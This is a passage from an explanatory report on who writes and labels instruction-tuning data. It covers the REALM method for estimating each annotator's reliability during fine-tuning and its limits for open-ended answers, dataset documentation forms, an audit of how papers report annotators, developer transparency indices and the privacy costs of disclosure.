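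For a dataset of written answers, asking writers about specific experience is probably more useful than asking about a broad label. Whether a writer has treated a burn in the past year may predict their answer about burns better than whether they are a nurse, since a nurse who works in psychiatry may not have seen a burn since training.

### The task can matter as much as the person

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people judge the same items in two different tasks. Despite the title, they studied preference data. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course judged chatbot replies in 720 conversations. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, chose the better of two. Two students judged each item.

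Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, at 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the students disagreed about different items in each format, with a correlation of only 0.2 between an item's disagreement in one and in the other. Individual students were also inconsistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the reply a student's ratings favoured matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time.

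Some of that inconsistency may not come from the format, because people also change their minds when they repeat the same task. Having the students do each format twice would have separated the two effects. The experiment also didn't compare groups with different backgrounds, but it is a good reason to give every group the same task in studies that do. If nurses write answers from scratch while laypeople edit a model's drafts, the answers may differ because of the task, and a label giving only the writer's profession would hide that.

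### Learning each annotator's reliability during training

The methods so far examine the data or test a model after training. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each annotator's expertise during fine-tuning. It needs only an ID for each annotator, whereas Yang and colleagues' experiment with clinical-trial summaries needed a separate set of expert labels.

The method applies to tasks with a fixed list of *K* possible labels. It treats each label as coming from one of two sources. With probability *β*ᵢ, annotator *i* chooses a label with the same probabilities as the model being trained. With probability 1 − *β*ᵢ, she guesses, and every label then has probability 1/*K*. If the model gives label *y* a probability of *q*<sub>y</sub> for the text in question, adding the two routes gives the probability that the annotator chooses it:

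$$P(\text{annotator } i \text{ chooses } y) = \frac{1-\beta_i}{K} + \beta_i\,q_y$$

As in ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of what the annotators did, summed over all the labels:

$$L(\theta, \beta) = -\sum_{\text{all labels}} \log\left[\frac{1-\beta_i}{K} + \beta_i\,q_y\right]$$

Training adjusts every annotator's *β* together with the model's parameters *θ*, and *q*<sub>y</sub> depends on *θ*. If every *β* is 1, the guessing term is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary loss.

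Differentiating the loss shows what changes. Each label's usual effect on the model is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{\beta_i\,q_y}{(1-\beta_i)/K + \beta_i\,q_y}$$

which is the probability that the label was not a guess. Suppose there are four options and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.1. If her *β* is 0.9, the weight is 0.78, and the model moves a good way toward her answer. If her *β* is 0.1, the weight is 0.04, and the model almost ignores her. Her *β* in turn rises when the model gives her label a probability above 1/*K* and falls when it gives a lower one. Annotators whose labels fit a pattern that the model can learn from the texts therefore gain influence.

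Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four datasets of real labels. The table gives the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model, which trains on one label per text in the first two results columns and on every available label in the last three. "Best combined label" means the better of two older methods that merge each text's labels before training.

| Dataset | One label: ordinary | One label: REALM | All labels: ordinary | All labels: best combined label | All labels: REALM |
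|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 61.5 |

REALM did best on the first three datasets, and again with a larger model. It made no real difference on the fourth, which trained raters of similar quality had labeled. The researchers made the pools more uneven than usual by keeping only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels, so REALM would probably help less with a typical pool.

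In tests with simulated annotators, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The largest gain was on questions with two options, where accuracy rose from 26.3% to 76.5%. Two of the three simulated annotators in that test were wrong nine times out of ten, so most of the labels were wrong and the ordinary model learned to usually choose the wrong answer. Careless people would probably be right about half the time, so this result is weak evidence about real annotators.

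The expertise estimates ranked the simulated annotators correctly. On OpenBookQA, annotators who were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time had *β* values of 0.82, 0.33 and 0.02. These values are lower than the accuracy rates because some guesses are right. With four options, an annotator with a *β* of one third would know the answers to a third of the questions and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 50%.

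A developer could use these values to test whether a group label predicts reliability. For example, if doctors and laypeople labelled the same medical texts, comparing the groups' average *β* would show whether the doctors were more reliable. Each person has one *β*, so someone who labelled many texts would still count as one person. Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't make such a comparison.

### Why this doesn't carry over to written answers

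REALM can't be applied directly to open-ended writing, as Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge, because written answers have no fixed list of options. Treating each token as a label doesn't work well, because a uniform guess among tokens doesn't resemble a poor answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a guess gives each one a probability of 0.00001. If a writer's *β* is 0.5 and the model gives her next token a probability of only 0.01, the weight is still 0.999. Almost any fluent sentence would count as expert, including one that recommends the wrong dose.

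Replacing the uniform guess with a more realistic model of bad writing would require defining bad writing. A language model's ordinary output might serve as the comparison, but then writers would appear more expert the less they sounded like the language model, even if they differed from it only because of an odd prose style.

Two written answers can also differ without either being wrong. The nurse who begins "Hold it under cool running water" and the office worker who begins "Sorry to hear that!" may both give good advice. A method that treats answers the model can predict as more reliable would favour the more common opening. Like the score for detecting workers who copy a model, it could wrongly flag an honest minority as careless, and a lone specialist is the most likely to give an answer that nobody else in the pool would.

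REALM also gives each annotator a single expertise value for a whole task, although a pharmacist may be reliable on drug interactions and unreliable on tax. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest letting expertise vary with the prompt. That would require enough overlap in the questions writers answer, because if only pharmacists answer the drug questions, a low value could mean either that the pharmacists are unreliable or that the questions are hard.

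## How annotator pools are documented

Testing whether a writer's background explains the data requires knowing who wrote each example. A dataset on its own doesn't contain that information, so researchers have proposed standard forms for recording it. The four main forms all first appeared before ChatGPT, and none has a question about annotators' experience with language models.

### What the standard forms cover

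Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed the oldest of the four, the data statement, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. It is a short description of the people behind a language dataset. Papers at the time disclosed very little. In two earlier surveys of conference papers, between 33% and 81% did not name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English. For both annotators and the people who developed the guidelines, Bender and Friedman suggest recording age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, and training in linguistics or another relevant discipline.

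The data statement fits instruction data awkwardly because it separates "speakers", who produce text, from "annotators", who label it. A nurse who writes an answer for the dataset is a speaker, and the suggested fields for speakers don't include training in a discipline. If she labelled someone else's answer, the suggested fields would cover her nursing degree. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) added language proficiency for both roles but kept relevant training for annotators only. Because the fields are only suggestions, dataset creators can add one for writers' qualifications if they think of it.

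In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) modelled their datasheets on those that come with every electronic component and describe its characteristics and recommended uses. The questions range from a dataset's purpose to its maintenance. They include who collected the data (students, crowdworkers or contractors, for example), how much those people earned, whether anyone verified self-reported information and whether a reader could identify individuals. None of the questions covers qualifications. Datasheets are still commonly recommended, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to a registry without one.

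Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, concentrate on the annotators. Their 25 questions include which perspectives the project sought or screened out, what instructions and pay people received, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data. They count experience of a problem as expertise, alongside formal training. In their invented example, a team labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity and chooses annotators affected by online harassment. The team records that such people may be more likely to call a tweet toxic, so users of the dataset know which way the choice of annotators may have shifted the labels.

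Díaz and colleagues also mention earlier research on labelling medical texts, in which experts sometimes marked a relation as stated in the text because they already knew it was true. Non-experts made this mistake less often. Expertise can therefore introduce errors as well as prevent them, which is a good reason to record it even for tasks that seem objective.

The fourth form is the Responsible NLP (natural language processing) Checklist, which authors complete when they submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It covers the full text of the instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, ethics approval, and the annotators' basic demographics and geography. Authors can answer "no" if they give a reason. Since the 2025 EMNLP conference, accepted papers have included their completed checklists as appendices (ACL Rolling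 Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so readers can compare the answers with the paper.

The checklist includes a question about the authors' use of AI assistants in research, coding and writing, so a researcher who had ChatGPT polish a paragraph should disclose it. It has no question about whether annotators used ChatGPT to write the dataset.

| Form | Expertise | Region and language | Pay | LLM experience | LLM-assisted writing |
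|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Relevant training, for people who label | First language, proficiency, language variety, place | Link to other documents (since 2021) | No field | Link to documents on automatic annotation (since 2021) |
| Datasheet | Type of worker, such as student or contractor | Only if the dataset identifies subgroups | Yes | No field | No field |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Perspectives sought or screened out | Summary of the pool's demographics | Yes | No field | No field |
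| ACL checklist | Recruitment, including students' field of study | Basic demographics and geography | Yes, with amounts | No field | Authors' own use only |

### What papers report

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how well papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main ACL venues described their annotators. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and ended up with 1,603 papers. Because one paper may use several groups of annotators, they treated each task separately, for a total of 2,667. For each task, they recorded 26 categories of information, including recruitment, pay, training and the handling of disagreements.

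Having people read so many papers would have cost too much, so the team used a language model. To choose one, they first built a reference set, for which people coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers, with at least two annotators per paper, and settled their disagreements. This took an estimated €6,300 of staff time. The team then compared six models with the reference set and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched it 79.9% of the time. Two people working independently had agreed with each other 79.2% of the time.

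The model matched the reference set on 87.5% of tasks for annotator training but only 53.1% for level of expertise, and people agreed with one another about level of expertise just 52.1% of the time. Both figures make the results for expertise among the least certain in the audit, partly because papers describe expertise so vaguely.

Each task received a score, which is the number of attributes a paper reports divided by the number that apply to the task:

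$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{|R_t|}{|A_t|}$$

Here *A*<sub>t</sub> is the set of attributes that apply to task *t*, and *R*<sub>t</sub> is the subset that the paper reports. Ten attributes apply to every task: guidelines, recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education, number of annotators, number of items, pay, and filtering of the results. The others depend on the task. For instance, agreement between annotators doesn't apply when only one person works on each item, as is usual when the task is to write text. Age, gender, nationality, country of residence and political orientation apply only when the task concerns subjective or social uses of language, such as hate speech.

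Suppose a paper describes a dataset of 600 answers written by 30 nurses. Eleven attributes apply, the ten general ones plus the number of annotators per item. The paper states how the team recruited the nurses, their profession, their degrees, their pay, how many there were, how many answers they wrote, and that one nurse wrote each answer. It omits the guidelines, training, language proficiency and filtering, so it scores 7/11, or 0.64.

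Naming the nurses' countries would not change the paper's score, because country of residence doesn't count for this task. Disclosing that a chatbot had drafted half the answers wouldn't change it either, because none of the 26 categories covers annotators' LLM experience or their use of a model for the task. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call for standards for reporting details such as the model's version and prompts when a model replaces the annotator. Neither set of standards covers a person who uses a chatbot to do her own annotation.

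The table gives the share of tasks for which papers reported some of the attributes.

| Attribute | All years | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90.4% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Expertise | 86.5% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Paid or unpaid | 55.9% | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Guidelines released | 34.1% | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 18.7% | 12.9% | 21.0% |
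| Country of residence | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% |

The 86.5% figure for expertise is too high because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Of the 1,606 tasks that might need some, papers stated a level of expertise for about 78%. The levels are also broad, so a tax lawyer who wrote answers on salvage claims would count as highly expert, just as a maritime lawyer would.

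The coding rules affect other figures too. The model was instructed to record education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts, even if the paper named no degree. This rule applied to 855 tasks, about four fifths of the 1,064 counted as reporting education. But a paper that said its annotators had no training counted as not reporting training. The 18.7% is therefore closer to the share of tasks for which papers described some training than to the share for which they said whether annotators were trained.

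Most of these tasks involved labels, ratings or comparisons. People wrote or rewrote text in only 303 of them (11%), and the overall rates may not hold for those tasks. The keyword search also favoured papers that mention their annotators in the title or abstract, which probably describe them better than average. However, papers that created a dataset, as instruction-data papers do, reported more than papers that used people to evaluate a model.

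### Why the 2022 checklist made no clear difference

ACL introduced its checklist around the start of 2022, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for a jump in the scores that year. They fitted the model

$$\text{score} = a + bt + cP + d(t \times P)$$

where *t* is time and *P* is 0 before 2022 and 1 afterwards. The terms with *P* allow the line to jump in 2022 and to continue at a different slope. The average score had risen steadily from 2018 to 2021. It moved up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

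One explanation for the lack of a sharp change in papers is that authors had already met many of the checklist's questions. The checklist drew heavily on one that another conference, NeurIPS, had used in 2021. Reviewers for the ACL's 2021 conference were already considering whether annotators had received fair pay, according to its *Ethics Review Questions*. Before the new checklist, ACL Rolling Review had pointed authors to separate ethics and reproducibility checklists, according to its *Arr Changes December* (2021). The conferences also adopted the new checklist at different times, so authors faced no sudden change in what they had to consider.

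The score also includes items that the checklist doesn't, such as annotators' training and language proficiency, so even full compliance with the checklist would not have ensured that papers reported them. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. The share of tasks with released guidelines roughly doubled between the two periods, while the share that reported filtering the results fell from 28.1% to 23.9%.

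Kunilovskaya and colleagues considered whether scores rose more slowly because the mix of papers had changed. Evaluations of models, which tend to report less, became much more common after 2022. But scores levelled off at about the same time for both evaluations and new datasets, so the changing mix can't fully explain the slowdown.

These findings don't prove that the checklist failed, because the analysis covers only four years on each side of the change and has no comparison group of similar papers without a checklist. Reporting might have stalled sooner without the checklist.

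### What companies have to disclose

The ACL's rules apply to people who want to publish at its conferences, so a company that trains a commercial model can publish nothing about its annotators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the official template is organised by type of source, such as public datasets, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. It has no field for annotators' qualifications, countries or LLM experience.

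Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the December 2025 edition of a voluntary assessment by academic researchers. Three indicators concern newly written or labelled human data. A developer should name its five largest sources of such data, give the instructions for each, and disclose how the workers are paid, where they are and what labour protections they have. Location is the closest of these to annotator background, and none of the three indicators requires a developer to disclose workers' expertise, first language or use of chatbots.

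Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average fell partly because Wan and colleagues raised the standard for several indicators, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

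*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) lists data labour among the areas in which most or all developers remained opaque across two editions. Some companies provided new information about it for the 2024 edition, but several of them reported that they didn't use human labour.

A company's overall score is a poor guide to what it discloses about its annotators, because a company could fail all three indicators and still score 97. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models, for example in their usage policies.

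### The case for disclosure and its costs

A developer choosing a dataset needs to know whether its writers' backgrounds suit the people and situations the model will serve. Gebru and colleagues compare this with drug trials, where including too few women, older people or members of some ethnic groups led to drugs that were more dangerous for those patients. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration promoted a plan to publish trial results by subgroup. Trials can report these results without naming patients, and dataset builders could similarly describe their writers without naming them.

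Experts in a small pool are harder to keep anonymous than people in a large trial. Suppose a record has a row for each of 50 experts, giving their profession, country and level of chatbot use. With five professions, five countries and three levels of use, there are 75 possible combinations. If all were equally likely, each expert would have a probability of (74/75)<sup>49</sup>, or about 52%, of being the only one with their combination, so about 26 of the 50 would be unique. A colleague who knew those three facts about one of them could find that expert's row and read everything else in it, such as age or pay.

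Even careful papers can come close to identifying individual annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues present Haber and colleagues' study of online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. The study describes 14 annotators by nationality, ethnicity, languages, gender and age, and one of them was from Flores, an Indonesian island. It gives separate totals for each trait, so a reader can't look up that person's age or gender, as they could in a table that combined the traits.

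Bender and colleagues advise projects to report demographics for the whole dataset rather than for individual annotators, and to use ranges when the pool is small. But outsiders then can't test, for example, whether nurses write differently from pharmacists, because they don't know which answers came from nurses.

Pseudonymous writer IDs solve part of this problem. The developer labels each example with a random code for its writer, and leaves out the writer's name and traits. Anyone can then calculate how unevenly the work is spread and avoid treating 100 answers by one person as independent evidence. The developer should use new codes for each dataset, so that the codes can't be used to connect a writer's work across projects.

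Writing style can still identify people, as it did with many of the anonymous conference reviewers. A code that links 400 answers gives an outsider a large sample of one person's style. Specialists are especially easy to identify, because many have published under their own names and only a few people may know their subject. Developers should tell writers about this risk before asking them to agree to the release. For a dataset on a rare disease, it may be safer to publish the distribution of work without the codes.

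Some traits are risky to collect. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting age, nationality and political orientation for work on subjective or social language, but warn against gathering sensitive information where it is unnecessary or unsafe. A writer's politics could well affect her answer about a labor strike, but probably not one about treating a burn. Bender and Friedman suggest asking people for permission to collect and publish such details. Asking permission protects people less when the person asking also decides who gets more work, so projects should let people decline without losing their place.

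Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A list of suppliers and specialists could show competitors which abilities a developer is trying to improve, and detailed guidelines could save them months of work. These concerns apply much less to a summary of annotators' professions, countries and chatbot use published after the model's release. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other companies, and developers that do so tend to be more open than those that serve consumers.

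Documentation also takes work. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a datasheet has more than fifty questions. The survey provides full datasheets for only three popular datasets and uses a much shorter form, the data brief, for the rest. A short form that every project completes would probably be more useful than a long one that most abandon.

A complete form can still be wrong because writers may borrow an account in another country or hide their use of a chatbot. A precise percentage based on their own reports can look more reliable than it is. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet isn't meant as proof of what a dataset contains. A record should therefore show how the developer knows each fact and, as Bender and colleagues recommend, state what the developer doesn't know. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether no writers used a chatbot or the developer never asked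 them.

Independent auditors can check details that the public can't see. The developer, or preferably an outside body such as a university, keeps a file that links the writer codes to people's backgrounds. Auditors compare a sample of entries with licences and payment records, run the statistical tests, and publish only group results. They could also confirm a company's figures without revealing its suppliers. The Transparency Index already has an indicator for whether a third party has direct access to the training data, and that access could include this file.

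### An example record

The record below describes an invented pool of 50 experts. It combines fields from the four forms with new ones for LLM experience, LLM-assisted writing and each writer's share of the work. A percentage after a headcount is that group's share of the answers.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 6,000 answers to 5,050 English prompts about medicines and home care | Dataset files |
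| Dates | March to August 2026 | Project log |
| Profession | 20 pharmacists (45%), 18 nurses (25%), 12 doctors (30%) | Public registers of licences |
| Country of residence | Britain 22 (52%), Kenya 14 (24%), India 14 (24%) | Identity documents and monthly video calls |
| First language | English 21, another language 29 | Self-report |
| Chatbot use in the 30 days before hiring | None 8 (10%), 1–10 days 17 (29%), 11 or more days 25 (61%) | Self-report |
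| Earlier annotation work | None 32, some 18 | Self-report |
| Knowledge of fine-tuning | 41 passed a short test when hired, the other 9 after training | Test results |
| Spread of work | Five people wrote 8% each, 15 wrote 2% each and 30 wrote 1% each; effective number of writers about 24 | Writer codes |
| Recruitment | Professional associations 30, a data supplier 20 | Project log |
| Pay | $70 an hour in all three countries, including time spent on training and reading guidelines | Payment records |
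| Guidelines and training | All three versions of the guidelines published with dates; a two-hour session and ten practice answers | Project log |
| Permitted LLM assistance | Grammar help allowed if disclosed, drafting banned; writers disclosed help with 900 answers (15%) | Self-report |
| Undisclosed LLM assistance | Unknown; reviewers removed 84 suspected answers before release | Reviewers' judgment |
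| Editing | Two reviewers changed 2,300 answers; the dataset includes both versions | Editing log |
| Shared prompts | The same 20 writers all answered 50 of the prompts | Writer codes |
| Age, gender and ethnicity | Not collected | Project decision |
| Access to linked backgrounds | A university holds the file; auditors may publish results for groups of at least five | Written agreement |

Each group's share of the answers matters as much as its share of the pool. Frequent chatbot users were half of the pool but wrote 61% of the answers. A developer worried about chatbot style could give those answers less weight, but would need the auditors' help to identify them because the public codes don't show who the frequent users were. Nurses were more than a third of the pool but wrote only a quarter of the answers, so a model trained on this dataset would be trained on fewer examples of how nurses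 explain things than their share of the pool suggests.

The separate totals hide how many of the doctors live in Kenya, which might be only one or two. But if one doctor withdrew and the team published new totals the next day, anyone could compare the two versions and learn that doctor's country, first language and chatbot use. The team should wait until several people have left before it updates the table.
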